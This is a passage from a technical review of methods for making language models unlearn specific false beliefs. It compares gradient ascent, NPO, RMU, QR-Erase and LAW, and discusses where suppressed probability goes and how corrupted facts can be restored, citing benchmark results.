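$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\beta r^{\beta-1}\,\nabla_\theta r}{1+r^\beta} = \frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}\,\nabla_\theta \log r.$$

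The starting model is fixed, so $\nabla_\theta \log r$ equals $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is the gradient of the gradient ascent objective. NPO is therefore gradient ascent multiplied by the weight

$$W = \frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}.$$

| Probability of the text compared with the start | $W$ at $\beta = 0.1$ | $W$ at $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged ($r = 1$) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
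| A tenth as probable ($r = 0.1$) | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| Ten billion times less probable ($r = 10^{-10}$) | 0.18 | 0.0000000002 |

At $\beta = 0.1$ the push hardly weakens until the text has become very improbable. Because $r$ compares whole texts, small changes to many tokens multiply. For a sentence to become ten billion times less probable, each token must fall to about a third of its original probability if the sentence has 20 tokens, but to about 0.3 percent if it has four. Training therefore lowers the probability of each word much more in a short statement like "Swallows are fish" than in a long one, and a developer with statements of mixed length should expect uneven results. A variant called SimNPO avoids this by averaging over the length of the text and dropping the comparison with the starting model.

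Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simple classifier, the distance NPO moves the weights from their starting point grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. Collapse is therefore slower but can still happen. When Di Gennaro and colleagues ran NPO without a retain set on news articles and on the Harry Potter books, the model lost all measured knowledge in both cases, as it did under gradient ascent.

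The optimizer may be partly responsible. Zhang and colleagues used AdamW, which divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. If the gradients for all the forget texts shrink together, the updates will shrink less than the gradients do.

NPO can also stop too early. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the margin, their term for the gap between the log-probability of the original answer and that of its strongest competitor at the token where the model was least certain. They tested 14 unlearning methods, including NPO, on Llama 3 models of three sizes. In 41 of the 42 cases, the margin stayed higher than in a model that had never seen the forget set. The exception was a form of gradient ascent that had ruined the model's general abilities.

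One explanation for why NPO stalls is that its push against the forget text weakens as that text becomes improbable, while the penalty that protects other text keeps raising the probability of related words. Once these two effects cancel out, more training with the same objective changes nothing. Even when the exact sentence has become very improbable, a model may still express the belief in other words, because the lost probability often moves to paraphrases (the squeezing effect).

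### Weighting individual words

In "Swallows are fish", only the last word makes the claim false. Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of the whole sentence, including words that the model needs for true statements.

Token-weighted ascent gives each token its own weight. Wang and colleagues proposed a version that multiplies each term by the token's current probability raised to a power $\alpha$:

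$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WGA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{F}}\left[\sum_{t} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{\alpha}\,\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

The gradient of $\log p$ equals $\nabla p / p$, and dividing by a small $p$ makes gradient ascent concentrate on tokens it has already suppressed. If each update treats the weight as a constant, setting $\alpha = 1$ cancels the division exactly. The gradient with respect to a token's logit then has magnitude $p(1-p)$, which approaches zero as the token becomes improbable. Wang and colleagues describe this effect as a kind of early stopping.

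These weights control how far suppression goes, but they don't concentrate it on the false word. In the earlier example, "are" had a probability of 0.5 and "fish" a probability of 0.1. Plain gradient ascent pushes on "are" with a strength of 0.5 and on "fish" with 0.9. Token-weighted ascent pushes on "are" with 0.25 and on "fish" with 0.09, so the harmless word gets almost three times as strong a push as the false one.

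A developer who knows which word is false can target that word directly. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that train only on the key part of each forget text, since much of the text is usually irrelevant to what the model should forget. For the swallow belief, the developer would put "Swallows are" in the prompt and lower the probability of "fish" alone. This is probably the most precise way to apply any of these objectives. It works less well when the error is spread over a whole sentence, as in a false account of how camouflage works, and it still targets only one wording of the belief.

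### Adding a retain penalty

Most current methods add a second term, computed on the retain set $\mathcal{R}$, that penalizes damage to other text. The full objective is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. One common penalty is the ordinary training loss on the retain set. Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the starting model:

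$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{R}}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p_{\theta_0}(v \mid x,y_{<t})\log\frac{p_{\theta_0}(v \mid x,y_{<t})}{p_\theta(v \mid x,y_{<t})}\right].$$

The inner sum covers every token $v$ the model could produce next. The average is zero only if every prediction on the retain set is unchanged.

The choice between the ordinary loss and the KL penalty matters more for false beliefs than for private data. Suppose the false belief is that swallows are fish, and a retain text contains "Swallows are birds". The ordinary loss raises the probability of "birds" after "Swallows are". The KL penalty pulls the probability of every possible next word, including "fish", back towards its original value, and so helps preserve the error. A developer who uses the KL penalty should keep passages that could prompt the false belief out of the retain set.

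Gradient ascent can still damage a model when a retain penalty is added. If the penalty is the ordinary loss on the retain text, the method is usually called gradient difference, and its objective is still unbounded. With $\lambda = 1$, the objective improves if the loss on the forget text rises by 10 while the loss on the retain text rises by 5, even though the retain text becomes about 150 times less probable. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that the gradient ascent term tends to dominate training.

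When Zhang and colleagues combined NPO with a retain loss on TOFU, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 2 improved both general usefulness and similarity to a model that had never seen the forget set. Between 2 and 5, usefulness kept rising but similarity fell. They suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the specific fact. A fluent answer with a new wrong fact is useful for hiding private data, but it does not correct a false belief.

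Li and colleagues compared several methods, all with retain penalties, on two benchmarks, TOFU and WMDP. On TOFU, they removed 10 percent of the data from a model with eight billion weights. WMDP contains multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and random guessing scores 0.25. For WMDP, they used a model with seven billion weights and measured its general knowledge with MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

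| Method | TOFU: forgetting | TOFU: usefulness | WMDP biology: accuracy | MMLU: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Gradient difference | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| NPO | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Token-weighted ascent | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| RMU (disturbs activations) | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.57 | 0.75 | not reported | not reported |

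NPO was effective at removing knowledge about invented authors, but it lowered the model's general knowledge score by 14 percentage points when the target was a large scientific subject. Token-weighted ascent preserved more general knowledge when removing the scientific subject, but it removed less knowledge about the invented authors.

Suppressing a handful of false beliefs is closer to the TOFU setting in which the forget set is only 1 percent of the data. In that setting, all four methods left the eight-billion-parameter model about as useful as before, but their forgetting scores were 0.31 to 0.35, compared with 0.53 for a retrained model. With very small forget sets, the more likely problem is that the model retains the old answer.

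### Disturbing the model's internal activations

Activation-based methods act inside the network. As a model reads text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations, which later layers use to choose the next word. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a method from 2024, trains the model to produce useless activations on the forget set. Its objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{F}}\left\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\right\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{R}}\left\|h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\right\|^2,$$

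where $h$ is the activation at a chosen layer, $u$ is a fixed random direction and $c$ is its length. The first term moves activations for forget texts towards a random point, and the second keeps activations for retain texts where they were. Both terms have a minimum of zero, so there is no endless push.

Li and colleagues found that RMU preserved general knowledge better than NPO or gradient difference did when the methods were used to unlearn hazardous biology. RMU's design suits this task because text about pathogens differs from most other text, so the model can treat the two differently.

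RMU is better at degrading a model's performance on a whole subject than at correcting a single false belief about it. A language model reads from left to right, so its activations at "Swallows are" are identical whether the next word is "fish" or "birds". If RMU disturbs those activations, it also interferes with the model's ability to produce the true answer. Including true sentences about swallows in the retain term could counteract this, but the forget and retain terms would then train the model toward different activations for the same words.

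RMU's results also vary a lot. Di Gennaro and colleagues found that on the TOFU benchmark it lowered the average probability of the forgotten answers only from 0.99 to 0.90. Li and colleagues found nearly complete forgetting in their largest model when they removed 10 percent of the data, but almost none in a three-billion-parameter model when they removed 1 percent. On a single belief, RMU is likely to fail, either by leaving the old answer in place or by making the model give vague or garbled answers about the whole subject.

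### Subtracting a learned change in the weights

In weight subtraction, the developer first trains a copy of the model on the false data. The copy's weights minus the original weights give $T_f$, the change produced by that training. The developer then subtracts $T_f$ from the original model's weights, on the assumption that the opposite change will weaken the same knowledge. The training raises the probability of the false data, so it avoids the problem with gradient ascent, which can keep lowering that probability without limit.

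Plain subtraction also removes whatever the false data has in common with useful data, such as grammar and vocabulary. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *QR-Erase*, remove the shared part first. They train on the retain set as well and find the main directions in which it changes each layer. If the columns of $Q_r$ are those directions, scaled to length 1 and at right angles to each other, the new weights of the layer are

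$$W' = W - \left(I - Q_r Q_r^{\top}\right)T_f.$$

To see what the bracket does, suppose the forget data changes two weights by $(3, 4)$ and the retain data changes only the first. The method then subtracts $(0, 4)$, which leaves the first weight unchanged.

Lizzo and Heck tried to remove arithmetic from a model with 70 billion weights while preserving its ability to solve a related set of mathematical problems. The basic method lowered arithmetic accuracy only from 99.5 to 81.3 percent. A second version, which changed only the layers where $T_f$ was larger than average, lowered it to 20.3 percent, while accuracy on the related problems fell only from 50.5 to 48.1 percent. Gradient ascent lowered arithmetic accuracy further, to 8.4 percent, but reduced accuracy on the related problems to 22.5 percent.

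The improvement from changing fewer layers is surprising, because the second version subtracts less in total. Lizzo and Heck conclude that finding the right layers matters more than exactly how the directions are found. That may be right, but a comparison that changed the same number of randomly chosen layers would make it more convincing.

On TOFU, the second version scored 0.61 for usefulness, compared with 0.62 for the starting model, and met the benchmark's standard for forgetting. Lizzo and Heck report usefulness scores of 0 for gradient ascent and gradient difference, and 0.23 for NPO. Di Gennaro and colleagues report 0.46, 0.56 and 0.53 for the same three methods. The studies may differ in their models and training settings, but the gap suggests that better tuning would have narrowed QR-Erase's advantage.

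These experiments removed whole skills and groups of authors, so they don't show whether subtraction can remove one proposition. Two difficulties seem likely. First, a model that already believes swallows are fish will learn little from being trained to say so, and $T_f$ may therefore contain mostly the style of the training sentences. Second, "Swallows are fish" has so much in common with "Swallows are birds" that removing the directions they share may leave almost nothing to subtract. In both cases the model would pass tests of its general abilities and still give the wrong answer.

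### Changing only the parts that store the fact

Qiu and colleagues point out that the choice of objective is separate from the choice of which weights to change. A developer could run NPO on a few layers and freeze the rest. This would at least protect the early layers, which Wang and colleagues found gradient ascent disturbs most.

Choosing which parts of the network to change is difficult. QR-Erase picks layers by the size of the weight change, which is easy to compute but gives little information about what each layer does. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposes mechanistic localization, which means finding the components used to recall a fact and changing those.

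Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Scale Knowledge Washing*, built on earlier work in model editing that located factual knowledge mainly in the multilayer perceptrons, the blocks in each layer that process one token position at a time. Their method, LAW, treats a weight matrix in such a block as a memory. An incoming activation, the key, retrieves an output, the value. To remove the fact that ChatGPT comes from OpenAI, LAW gives the model the words "ChatGPT is developed by" and records the key at the last word. It then looks for a change $\Delta$ to the matrix that solves

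$$\max_{\Delta}\ \|\Delta K_w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\|\Delta K\|^2}{\|K\|^2} \le \beta,$$

where $K_w$ contains the keys of the facts to remove and $K$ contains keys for the model's knowledge in general. LAW approximates the general keys with Wikipedia text. The first expression disturbs the output for the chosen facts as much as possible, and the second limits the disturbance to everything else. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in NPO.) The result depended heavily on where the search for $\Delta$ started, so LAW begins from an edit that makes the model end the text where the fact would have appeared.

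LAW specifies its target more exactly than the other methods, as a subject, a relation and an object. A developer could specify "swallow", "is a kind of" and "fish" without any training texts. But the calculation of $\Delta$ hardly uses the object. The key comes from the words before the object, and the change disturbs whatever the model would have output next. LAW is meant to produce a random or empty answer, which would remove a weak true belief along with a strong false one.

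A differently worded question could also produce a different key and retrieve the old fact. Localized methods therefore tend to leave a model that gives an empty answer to one phrasing and the old answer to another. The place where a model recalls a fact is also not necessarily the best place to change it, since other components may hold copies of the fact or be able to reconstruct it.

### Choosing a method and deciding when to stop

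No method here has been shown to remove a single false proposition cleanly. The benchmarks test unlearning of authors, articles, books and whole subjects, so the table's judgments of precision are based mostly on how each method works.

| Method | What it needs | Precision for one proposition | Typical failure | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Forget set | Moderate; high if only the false word counts | Collapse | Repeated words; damage to unrelated answers |
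| NPO | Forget set and a copy of the starting model | Same as gradient ascent | Belief survives in other words; slower collapse | Fluent paraphrases of the old claim |
| Token-weighted ascent | Forget set and per-token weights | High if the developer chooses the tokens | Too little suppression | Old answer remains likely |
| Added retain penalty | Retain set, plus the starting model for the KL version | Depends on how close the retain set is to the belief | Penalty too weak or too strong | Damage to other answers, or no change |
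| RMU | Forget set, retain set and a choice of layer | Low; acts on subjects | Little effect, or loss of the whole subject | Unchanged or garbled answers |
| QR-Erase | Extra training on the forget and retain sets | Unknown; tested on skills and sets of authors | Shared directions leave little to subtract | Wrong answer survives with general ability intact |
| LAW | The fact as subject, relation and object; general text | High for one phrasing | Other phrasings escape | Empty answer to one question, old answer to the next |

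When a developer wants to suppress only a few false beliefs, and each has an identifiable false word, applying NPO to that word with a retain penalty is a reasonable starting point. To stop training at the right time, the developer should set the stopping conditions before it begins.

The first condition is that the false word no longer dominates its most probable alternatives, which is when Di Gennaro and colleagues stop training. Suppose the model gives "fish" a probability of 0.40 after "Swallows are", and the three most probable alternatives have a combined probability of 0.40. The share of "fish" among these four words is 0.5. If training changes the probabilities to 0.08 and 0.52, the share falls to about 0.13, and "fish" counts as suppressed under a threshold of 0.2. Their method, MASC, stops lowering each token's probability once its share is safely below the threshold, and ends training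 when few enough tokens in a sample of 8 to 16 forget texts remain above it.

This rule also limits how often the model can repeat a text exactly. If at least 80 percent of the tokens in a ten-token sentence have probabilities at or below the 0.2 threshold, the probability of the full sentence is at most $0.2^8$, or about 0.0003 percent. The limit doesn't apply to paraphrases, so a developer should also check the probability of the false word in phrasings that were not in the forget set.

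On TOFU, MASC took 88 seconds, compared with 307 for gradient ascent and 856 for NPO, and left the model as useful as before. On news articles, however, the model's score on knowledge it should have kept fell from 55 to 23. The stopping rule also can't simply be added to another method. With gradient difference and SimNPO, the share of dominant tokens barely changed during training, so the rule would never have ended it. Using the rule with any other objective therefore also requires a maximum number of updates.

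The second condition is a limit on damage, such as the largest acceptable rise in loss on ordinary text outside both the forget set and the retain set. The developer should also read a few complete answers at every check, since the model that repeated "always" had perfect forgetting scores. Gradient ascent on a small forget set requires a check after every update, because the best version of the model may last for only one or two updates. NPO with a retain penalty usually changes the model slowly enough to check once per pass through the data.

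If the false word's probability stops falling before it reaches the target, more passes are unlikely to help, given the balance that Yin and colleagues describe. Lowering $\lambda$ or removing retain texts that support the false belief is more likely to work. If every saved version either still gives the wrong answer or exceeds the limit on damage, the developer should keep the original model.

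## What the model says once a false belief is suppressed

When unlearning makes a model less likely to complete "Swallows are" with "fish", the lost probability goes to other continuations, because the probabilities must sum to one. Whether the new answer is better depends largely on which continuations were already likely.

### Where the lost probability goes

Suppose, for simplicity, that the model chooses among a few complete answers and that training can move the logit of each answer directly. If answer $v$ has logit $z_v$, its probability is

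$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

Gradient ascent on the false answer $f$ minimizes $\log p_f = z_f - \log\sum_u e^{z_u}$. The derivative of this expression is $1-p_f$ with respect to $z_f$, and $-p_v$ with respect to the logit of any other answer. A step of size $\eta$ moves each logit against its derivative:

$$\Delta z_f = \eta\,(p_f - 1), \qquad \Delta z_v = \eta\, p_v \quad (v \neq f).$$

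The false answer's logit falls, and every other logit rises in proportion to its answer's existing probability. The most likely alternative therefore gets the largest increase, whether or not it is true.

The following example uses invented numbers and a step size of 2.

| Answer | Start | First change in logit | After one step | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | 0.70 | −0.60 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
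| Paraphrase of the false claim | 0.20 | +0.40 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Truth | 0.08 | +0.16 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Anything else | 0.02 | +0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The fourth column comes from multiplying each starting probability by $e^{\Delta z}$, which gives 0.384, 0.298, 0.094 and 0.021, and dividing each result by their total of 0.797. The paraphrase gains about 80 percent of the probability that the false claim loses, and the truth gains about 17 percent.

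After three steps the false claim's probability is close to zero, but the truth is also less likely than at the start. For any two remaining answers $a$ and $b$, each step multiplies the ratio $p_a/p_b$ by $e^{\eta(p_a-p_b)}$, which increases the relative advantage of the more likely answer. The paraphrase starts 2.5 times as likely as the truth and ends about 16 times as likely.

*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) gives a simpler derivation, which assumes that the remaining answers keep their ratios. The paraphrase would then end at $0.20/0.30 \approx 0.67$ and the truth at 0.27. The paraphrase ends up more probable than the truth in both derivations, but the simpler one leaves out the growth of the paraphrase's relative lead.

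Negative preference optimization (NPO) multiplies the same logit changes by a shrinking weight, so it shifts probability in the same direction and differs mainly in how soon the changes become small.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* slightly overstates its case when it describes the shift towards equivalent answers as a mathematical consequence of the formula that turns logits into probabilities. The formula guarantees that the lost probability goes to other answers, but it goes to a paraphrase only if the model already ranks one highly. If the truth and the paraphrase swapped places in the table, the truth would rise from 0.20 to 0.37 in one step. A real network also computes all its logits from shared weights, so they don't move as independently as they do here.

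### Evidence that paraphrases gain

Li and colleagues call this movement of probability the squeezing effect, and they found it in models trained on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. One question is what language the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in. The original answer was that she typically writes in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, a one-billion-weight model answered, "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the original answer had dropped from 0.98 to 0.06, and a score for wording shared with that answer had dropped from 1.00 to 0.20. Both measures suggested that the unlearning had worked, but the model had given the same fact in fewer words.

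To see whether this was typical, they sampled many answers from the original model and sorted them into three bands by probability. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated how close each answer was in meaning to the answer meant to be forgotten. The most probable fifth of the answers were closest. Answers from the NPO model scored only slightly below that band, and well above answers from a model retrained without the forget set.

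They also tracked these bands during training. Both gradient ascent and NPO at first raised the probability of the most likely alternatives. Under gradient ascent, this pattern later disappeared as the model collapsed, while under NPO the alternatives stayed probable. NPO's main advantage over gradient ascent is its stability, so this advantage also preserves the paraphrases.

The ratings may be unreliable because a judge could read the similarity scale either way. In the judge's instructions, a higher score is better, but the top score is defined as identical meaning, which is a failure in unlearning. The probability curves are firmer evidence because they don't depend on the judge.

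*ReLearn* (2025) reports a similar "probability seesaw" on a different benchmark. A Llama 2 model had several likely candidates for the next token, and after NPO the second most likely became the most likely. A Gemma model had a single dominant candidate, and suppressing it spread the probability across more or less random tokens. The logit formula would predict this difference, because when no alternative has much probability, the other logits all barely rise and none gains a lead over the rest.

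A developer should therefore expect different failures from different beliefs. A false belief that the model can express in several likely ways will tend to come back reworded, while one that it states in only one form may be replaced by nonsense. *Unlearners Can Lie* reports a third outcome, in which gradient-ascent methods produce spurious "I don't know" answers. These are less harmful than a reworded false belief, but the model still can't answer the question.

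### Suppressing the model's own likely answers

Suppressing an answer moves its probability to other answers the model was already likely to give, so Li and colleagues suppress those as well. They call this bootstrapping because part of the forget set comes from the model itself.

At each position in the forget text, gradient ascent penalizes only the token that appears there. The token version moves a share $\lambda$ of that penalty to the model's $k$ most probable tokens, in proportion to their probabilities. In one experiment, the best settings were $\lambda = 0.2$ and $k = 10$. The sequence version has the model write several complete answers to each prompt and adds them to the forget set. It catches paraphrases that begin with a different word, which the token version can miss, but it takes longer to train and needs more memory for every added answer.

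The table gives their main comparisons. The TOFU results are for a model with eight billion weights, and higher scores mean more forgetting and more usefulness.

| Test | NPO | Token version | Sequence version | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 10 percent removed: forgetting / usefulness | 0.57 / 0.70 | 0.57 / 0.70 | 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.57 / 0.75 |
| TOFU, 5 percent removed | 0.49 / 0.57 | 0.51 / 0.67 | 0.53 / 0.70 | 0.57 / 0.67 |
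| TOFU, 1 percent removed | 0.31 / 0.74 | 0.34 / 0.71 | 0.37 / 0.71 | 0.53 / 0.74 |
| Dangerous biology / general knowledge: accuracy | 0.27 / 0.44 | 0.26 / 0.52 | 0.26 / 0.54 | not reported |
| News articles: knowledge of forgotten / kept articles | 0.33 / 0.47 | 0.33 / 0.46 | 0.33 / 0.48 | 0.32 / 0.56 |

The clearest gain is in general knowledge, of which the sequence version kept ten percentage points more than NPO while forgetting about as much biology. On TOFU, the improvement depends on the size of the forget set and is negligible at 10 percent. At 1 percent, the setting closest to correcting a few false beliefs, even the sequence version remains far from the retrained model. On the Harry Potter books, both versions forgot too much. Their knowledge of the forgotten text fell to zero, while a retrained model still scored 0.30. On the knowledge they were meant to keep, they scored 0.39,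 compared with 0.69 for the retrained model.

The one-step calculation doesn't explain why the token version works. In the invented example with $\lambda = 0.2$, if the pressure is spread over the false claim and its paraphrase, the calculation has the paraphrase rising to 0.34 instead of 0.37, which is still a large gain. Yet Li and colleagues report that the probabilities of likely alternatives fell steadily during training. The shared weights or the retain penalty may account for the difference, since the calculation includes neither.

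Both versions were designed to suppress private and dangerous knowledge, for which any other answer is acceptable. For the question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, the token version produced a fluent but false statement that her works are mostly in "the Taiwanese dialect". The sequence version produced a garbled sentence that named no language.

A further risk with false beliefs is that the model's likely answers may include the truth. If the truth has a probability of 0.08 and the developer samples four answers, the chance that at least one is true is $1 - 0.92^4$, or about 28 percent. Training would then suppress the answer the developer wants. A developer who uses the sequence version should check the sampled answers and suppress only the false ones.

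### Recovering an earlier correct answer

Sometimes the model gave the right answer before it trained on bad data. Researchers first studied this situation as data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the training data. The 2024 term "corrective machine unlearning" refers to removing the influence of such manipulated data. The early work mostly used image classifiers.

*Potion* (2024) covers cases where a model's owner has found only some of the poisoned training examples. Retraining without those examples isn't enough, because the rest of the poison is still in the data. One leading unlearning method removed much of the poison's effect but severely damaged the classifier. *Potion* proposes a gentler, repeated procedure that uses falling accuracy on the known poison to estimate how much of the unknown poison's effect has been removed. *Delta-Influence* (2024) starts from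 as little as one wrong prediction and uses influence functions to find the training examples responsible. The owner can then retrain without them or make the model unlearn them.

Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024), in *RESTOR*, extended the question to language models. Their goal, which they call restorative unlearning, is that once false data is removed, the model should return to the correct answers it gave before it was trained on that data. A model that replaces one wrong answer with another does not meet this goal, even if it has forgotten the false data.

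They collected 1,051 facts about 50 people from Wikidata, such as birthplaces, occupations and awards. The clean model, Llama-3 8B, answered 65.8 percent correctly. They then replaced true values with plausible false ones and had GPT-4 write 3,000 passages, each with five false facts about one person. In the main setting, each passage also contained 20 unrelated true facts, four for each false one. Training on these passages lowered the model's accuracy to 45.7 percent.

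Adding unrelated true facts made the corruption worse. The model's score fell by 4.4 percentage points with passages containing only false facts, and by 21.4 with passages containing five true facts for each false one. Rezaei and colleagues attribute this to the longer and more varied text. A model may therefore learn a false claim more easily from an otherwise accurate article than from a list of errors.

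Next they tried to undo the damage with gradient ascent, NPO and a KL method, which pushes the model's predictions on the false passages away from those of the corrupted model. All three methods also trained the model on ordinary web text to preserve its fluency, but none trained it on the correct facts about these people.

| Result | NPO | KL method | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after unlearning | 63.4% | 42.0% | 35.3% |
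| Lost answers: correct answer recovered | 73% | 39% | 21% |
| Lost answers: new wrong answer | 20% | 50% | 66% |
| Lost answers: false answer unchanged | 6% | 11% | 12% |
| Surviving correct answers that became wrong | 4% | 26% | 32% |
| Accuracy when unlearning only the false sentences | 60.5% | 57.7% | 47.5% |

"Lost answers" are questions that the clean model got right and the corrupted model got wrong.

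Gradient ascent usually removed the false answer but seldom restored the true one. In one example, the clean model correctly gave Nelson Mandela's occupation as politician, the corrupted model gave musician, and after gradient ascent the answer was writer. The corrupted model still gave his birthplace correctly as Mvezo, but gradient ascent changed that answer to Johannesburg. Gradient ascent and NPO both lowered the probability of the false answers, but only NPO substantially raised the probability of the original ones. Gradient ascent instead raised the probability of other plausible answers, which is consistent with the Mandela example.

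NPO's accuracy of 63.4 percent slightly overstates its recovery, because at least 4.6 percentage points must come from questions that the clean model got wrong. NPO's recovery and survival rates would account for only about 58.8 percent, even if the clean model also gave every correct answer that the corrupted model gave.

Isolating the false sentences greatly helped the two weaker methods. When given whole passages, they also lower the probability of 20 true facts in each passage, which probably explains much of the damage. A developer who uses gradient ascent should therefore cut each forget text down to its false claim. NPO did slightly worse with isolated sentences.

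Two features of the setup made recovery easier. Corruption and unlearning both used LoRA, which represents the change to a model's weights with a small number of trainable values. The change that unlearning had to reverse was therefore compact and in a known form. The researchers also used 100 of the correct facts to choose the training settings, although none of the methods trained on them. A developer with no correct answers could not tune the methods this way.

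### When the truth returns by itself

NPO moved probability to the truth in RESTOR and to paraphrases on TOFU. These results can both fit the squeezing effect if the probability moves to the answers that were already most likely. The questions in TOFU are about invented authors, so the model has learned only one answer to each, and the most likely alternatives mostly restate that answer. In RESTOR, the model had learned the true answer long before the false one, and the true answer was probably still among the most likely alternatives.

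The pattern of recovery supports this explanation. Rezaei and colleagues grouped the questions by type and found that NPO restored more correct answers for types the clean model had answered more accurately. The model recovered most of its correct answers about citizenship and spoken languages, but it tended to replace false answers about causes of death and awards with new errors.

The corruption may also have been shallower than it looks. In a separate test, the researchers trained the model on false facts about only 25 of the 50 people. Accuracy fell from 66.3 to 48.7 percent on those 25, and almost as much on the other 25, from 65.0 to 50.3 percent. The model had apparently learned to answer certain types of question wrongly for everybody. Reversing one such tendency could restore many answers at once, which would be easier than repairing hundreds of separate facts.

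How well a method recovers answers also depends on the model and the passages. With Mistral 7B, corruption lowered accuracy from 52.0 to 35.0 percent, and NPO raised it only to 42.5 percent. The KL method did slightly better, at 44.9 percent, when given only the false sentences. In another experiment with Llama, GPT-4 wrote the unrelated text first and then inserted the false facts. Gradient ascent, which had lowered accuracy in the main experiment, raised it here from 39.8 to 53.3 percent, so it does not always fail. NPO still did best, at 62.1 percent.

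Every method failed when the corruption was broad. The researchers took about 3,100 passages from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and replaced common names with those of five target people. In one altered passage, the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau has a role in the musical *Dreamgirls*. Accuracy on the five people fell from 67.3 to 30.9 percent. It was 32.4 percent after gradient ascent, 31.2 percent after NPO and 28.4 percent after the KL method. The methods made the corrupted answers slightly less probable but did not make the original answers more probable.

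Rezaei and colleagues say the reasons for this failure remain unclear. One possible reason is that the altered passages rarely state a false answer to any test question. A passage about *Dreamgirls* gives no birthplace for Cousteau, so making the passage less probable doesn't directly make a wrong birthplace less probable. Much real misinformation may resemble this case more than the main experiment, because many passages together create the false impression and no single sentence states it.

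### False beliefs with no earlier truth

A model can form an implicit false belief by combining other information. This raises a problem that RESTOR did not test, so the following argument is an inference from the results above.

RESTOR starts with a model that answers correctly, adds false data and then tries to remove that data's effect. A model that came to treat swallows as fish during its original training may never have classified them correctly, so there may be no earlier correct answer to restore. Suppressing the belief would then shift probability to the next most likely answer, which might be "mammals" or "reptiles". The same applies to an explicit false belief if the model was trained on the false statement before it learned the true one, or never learned the true one.

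*Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) gives this some indirect support. It proves that an unlearning algorithm can need to learn something new to match a model retrained without the deleted data. In the paper's simplified setting, two signals could predict the correct label, but a small group of examples cancels out one of them. A model trained on all the data therefore relies entirely on the other, an easy shortcut. A model retrained without those examples learns the signal that the first model never used.

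Unlearning methods that start from the first model handle this badly. After training on random labels for the deleted examples, the model still relied mostly on the shortcut when the deleted group was small. Gradient ascent eventually reached the right balance between the signals but could take almost as long as retraining from scratch. In tests on image classifiers, Dolgova and colleagues found that eight unlearning methods often failed to recover the features of a retrained model even when they did well on standard measures. None of these experiments involved language models or factual statements, so they show only that removing an influence is sometimes not enough.

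A model may have learned the truth even if it didn't answer correctly earlier. The model that Niwa and colleagues tested answered the question about gills correctly after a reminder that swallows are not fish, so it had evidently learned enough about swallows. It may not have learned as much about a less familiar animal, such as the gyrfalcon.

Before any training, a developer can check which answer is likely to replace the false one by asking the original model the question in several phrasings and ranking its answers by probability. In the invented example, the false claim and its paraphrase have a combined probability of 0.90, and the true answer has 0.08 of the remaining 0.10, so suppressing both the claim and its paraphrase would probably make the true answer the most likely. If other false answers rank above the true one, suppression will probably replace one false answer with another,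 and the developer will also have to train the model on the true answer.

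## Strengthening the true belief at the same time

When the truth is not among a model's likely answers, the developer has to supply it. Developers can suppress the false belief alone, teach the true one alone, combine both aims in one objective, or suppress first and teach afterwards.

### Suppressing alone and teaching alone

A model can stop giving a false answer without learning to give the true one. *RePAIR* (Rachapudi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a user tell a model in conversation to forget something. The system compares the model's activations on the unwanted text with its activations on refusals such as "I don't know", then calculates new weights that move the first towards the second. On misinformation, the faster version of the system lowered the rate at which Llama-3-8B reproduced the unwanted answers from 83.7 percent to zero in under three minutes.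 Accuracy on other questions fell only from 86.3 to 84.5 percent. The paper calls this misinformation correction, but the model learns to decline, so someone who asks it whether swallows have gills would get neither the false answer nor the true one.

Adding a positive term to the objective doesn't solve this if the term contains no facts. *Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combines three losses: one pushes the model away from bad answers, one draws it towards good answers, and one is computed on ordinary questions. The positive loss is the distance between the model's output and the average of many acceptable outputs, and that average contains no information specific to the question. For a question about which of two tennis players won more Grand Slam titles, the target answer is an apology for not having enough information.

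Teaching alone means finetuning (further training of a finished model) on the true statement. This also lowers the false belief, because a rise in one answer's probability must come out of the others. In the simplified model of complete answers with separate logits, a finetuning step of size $\eta$ on the truth $t$ gives

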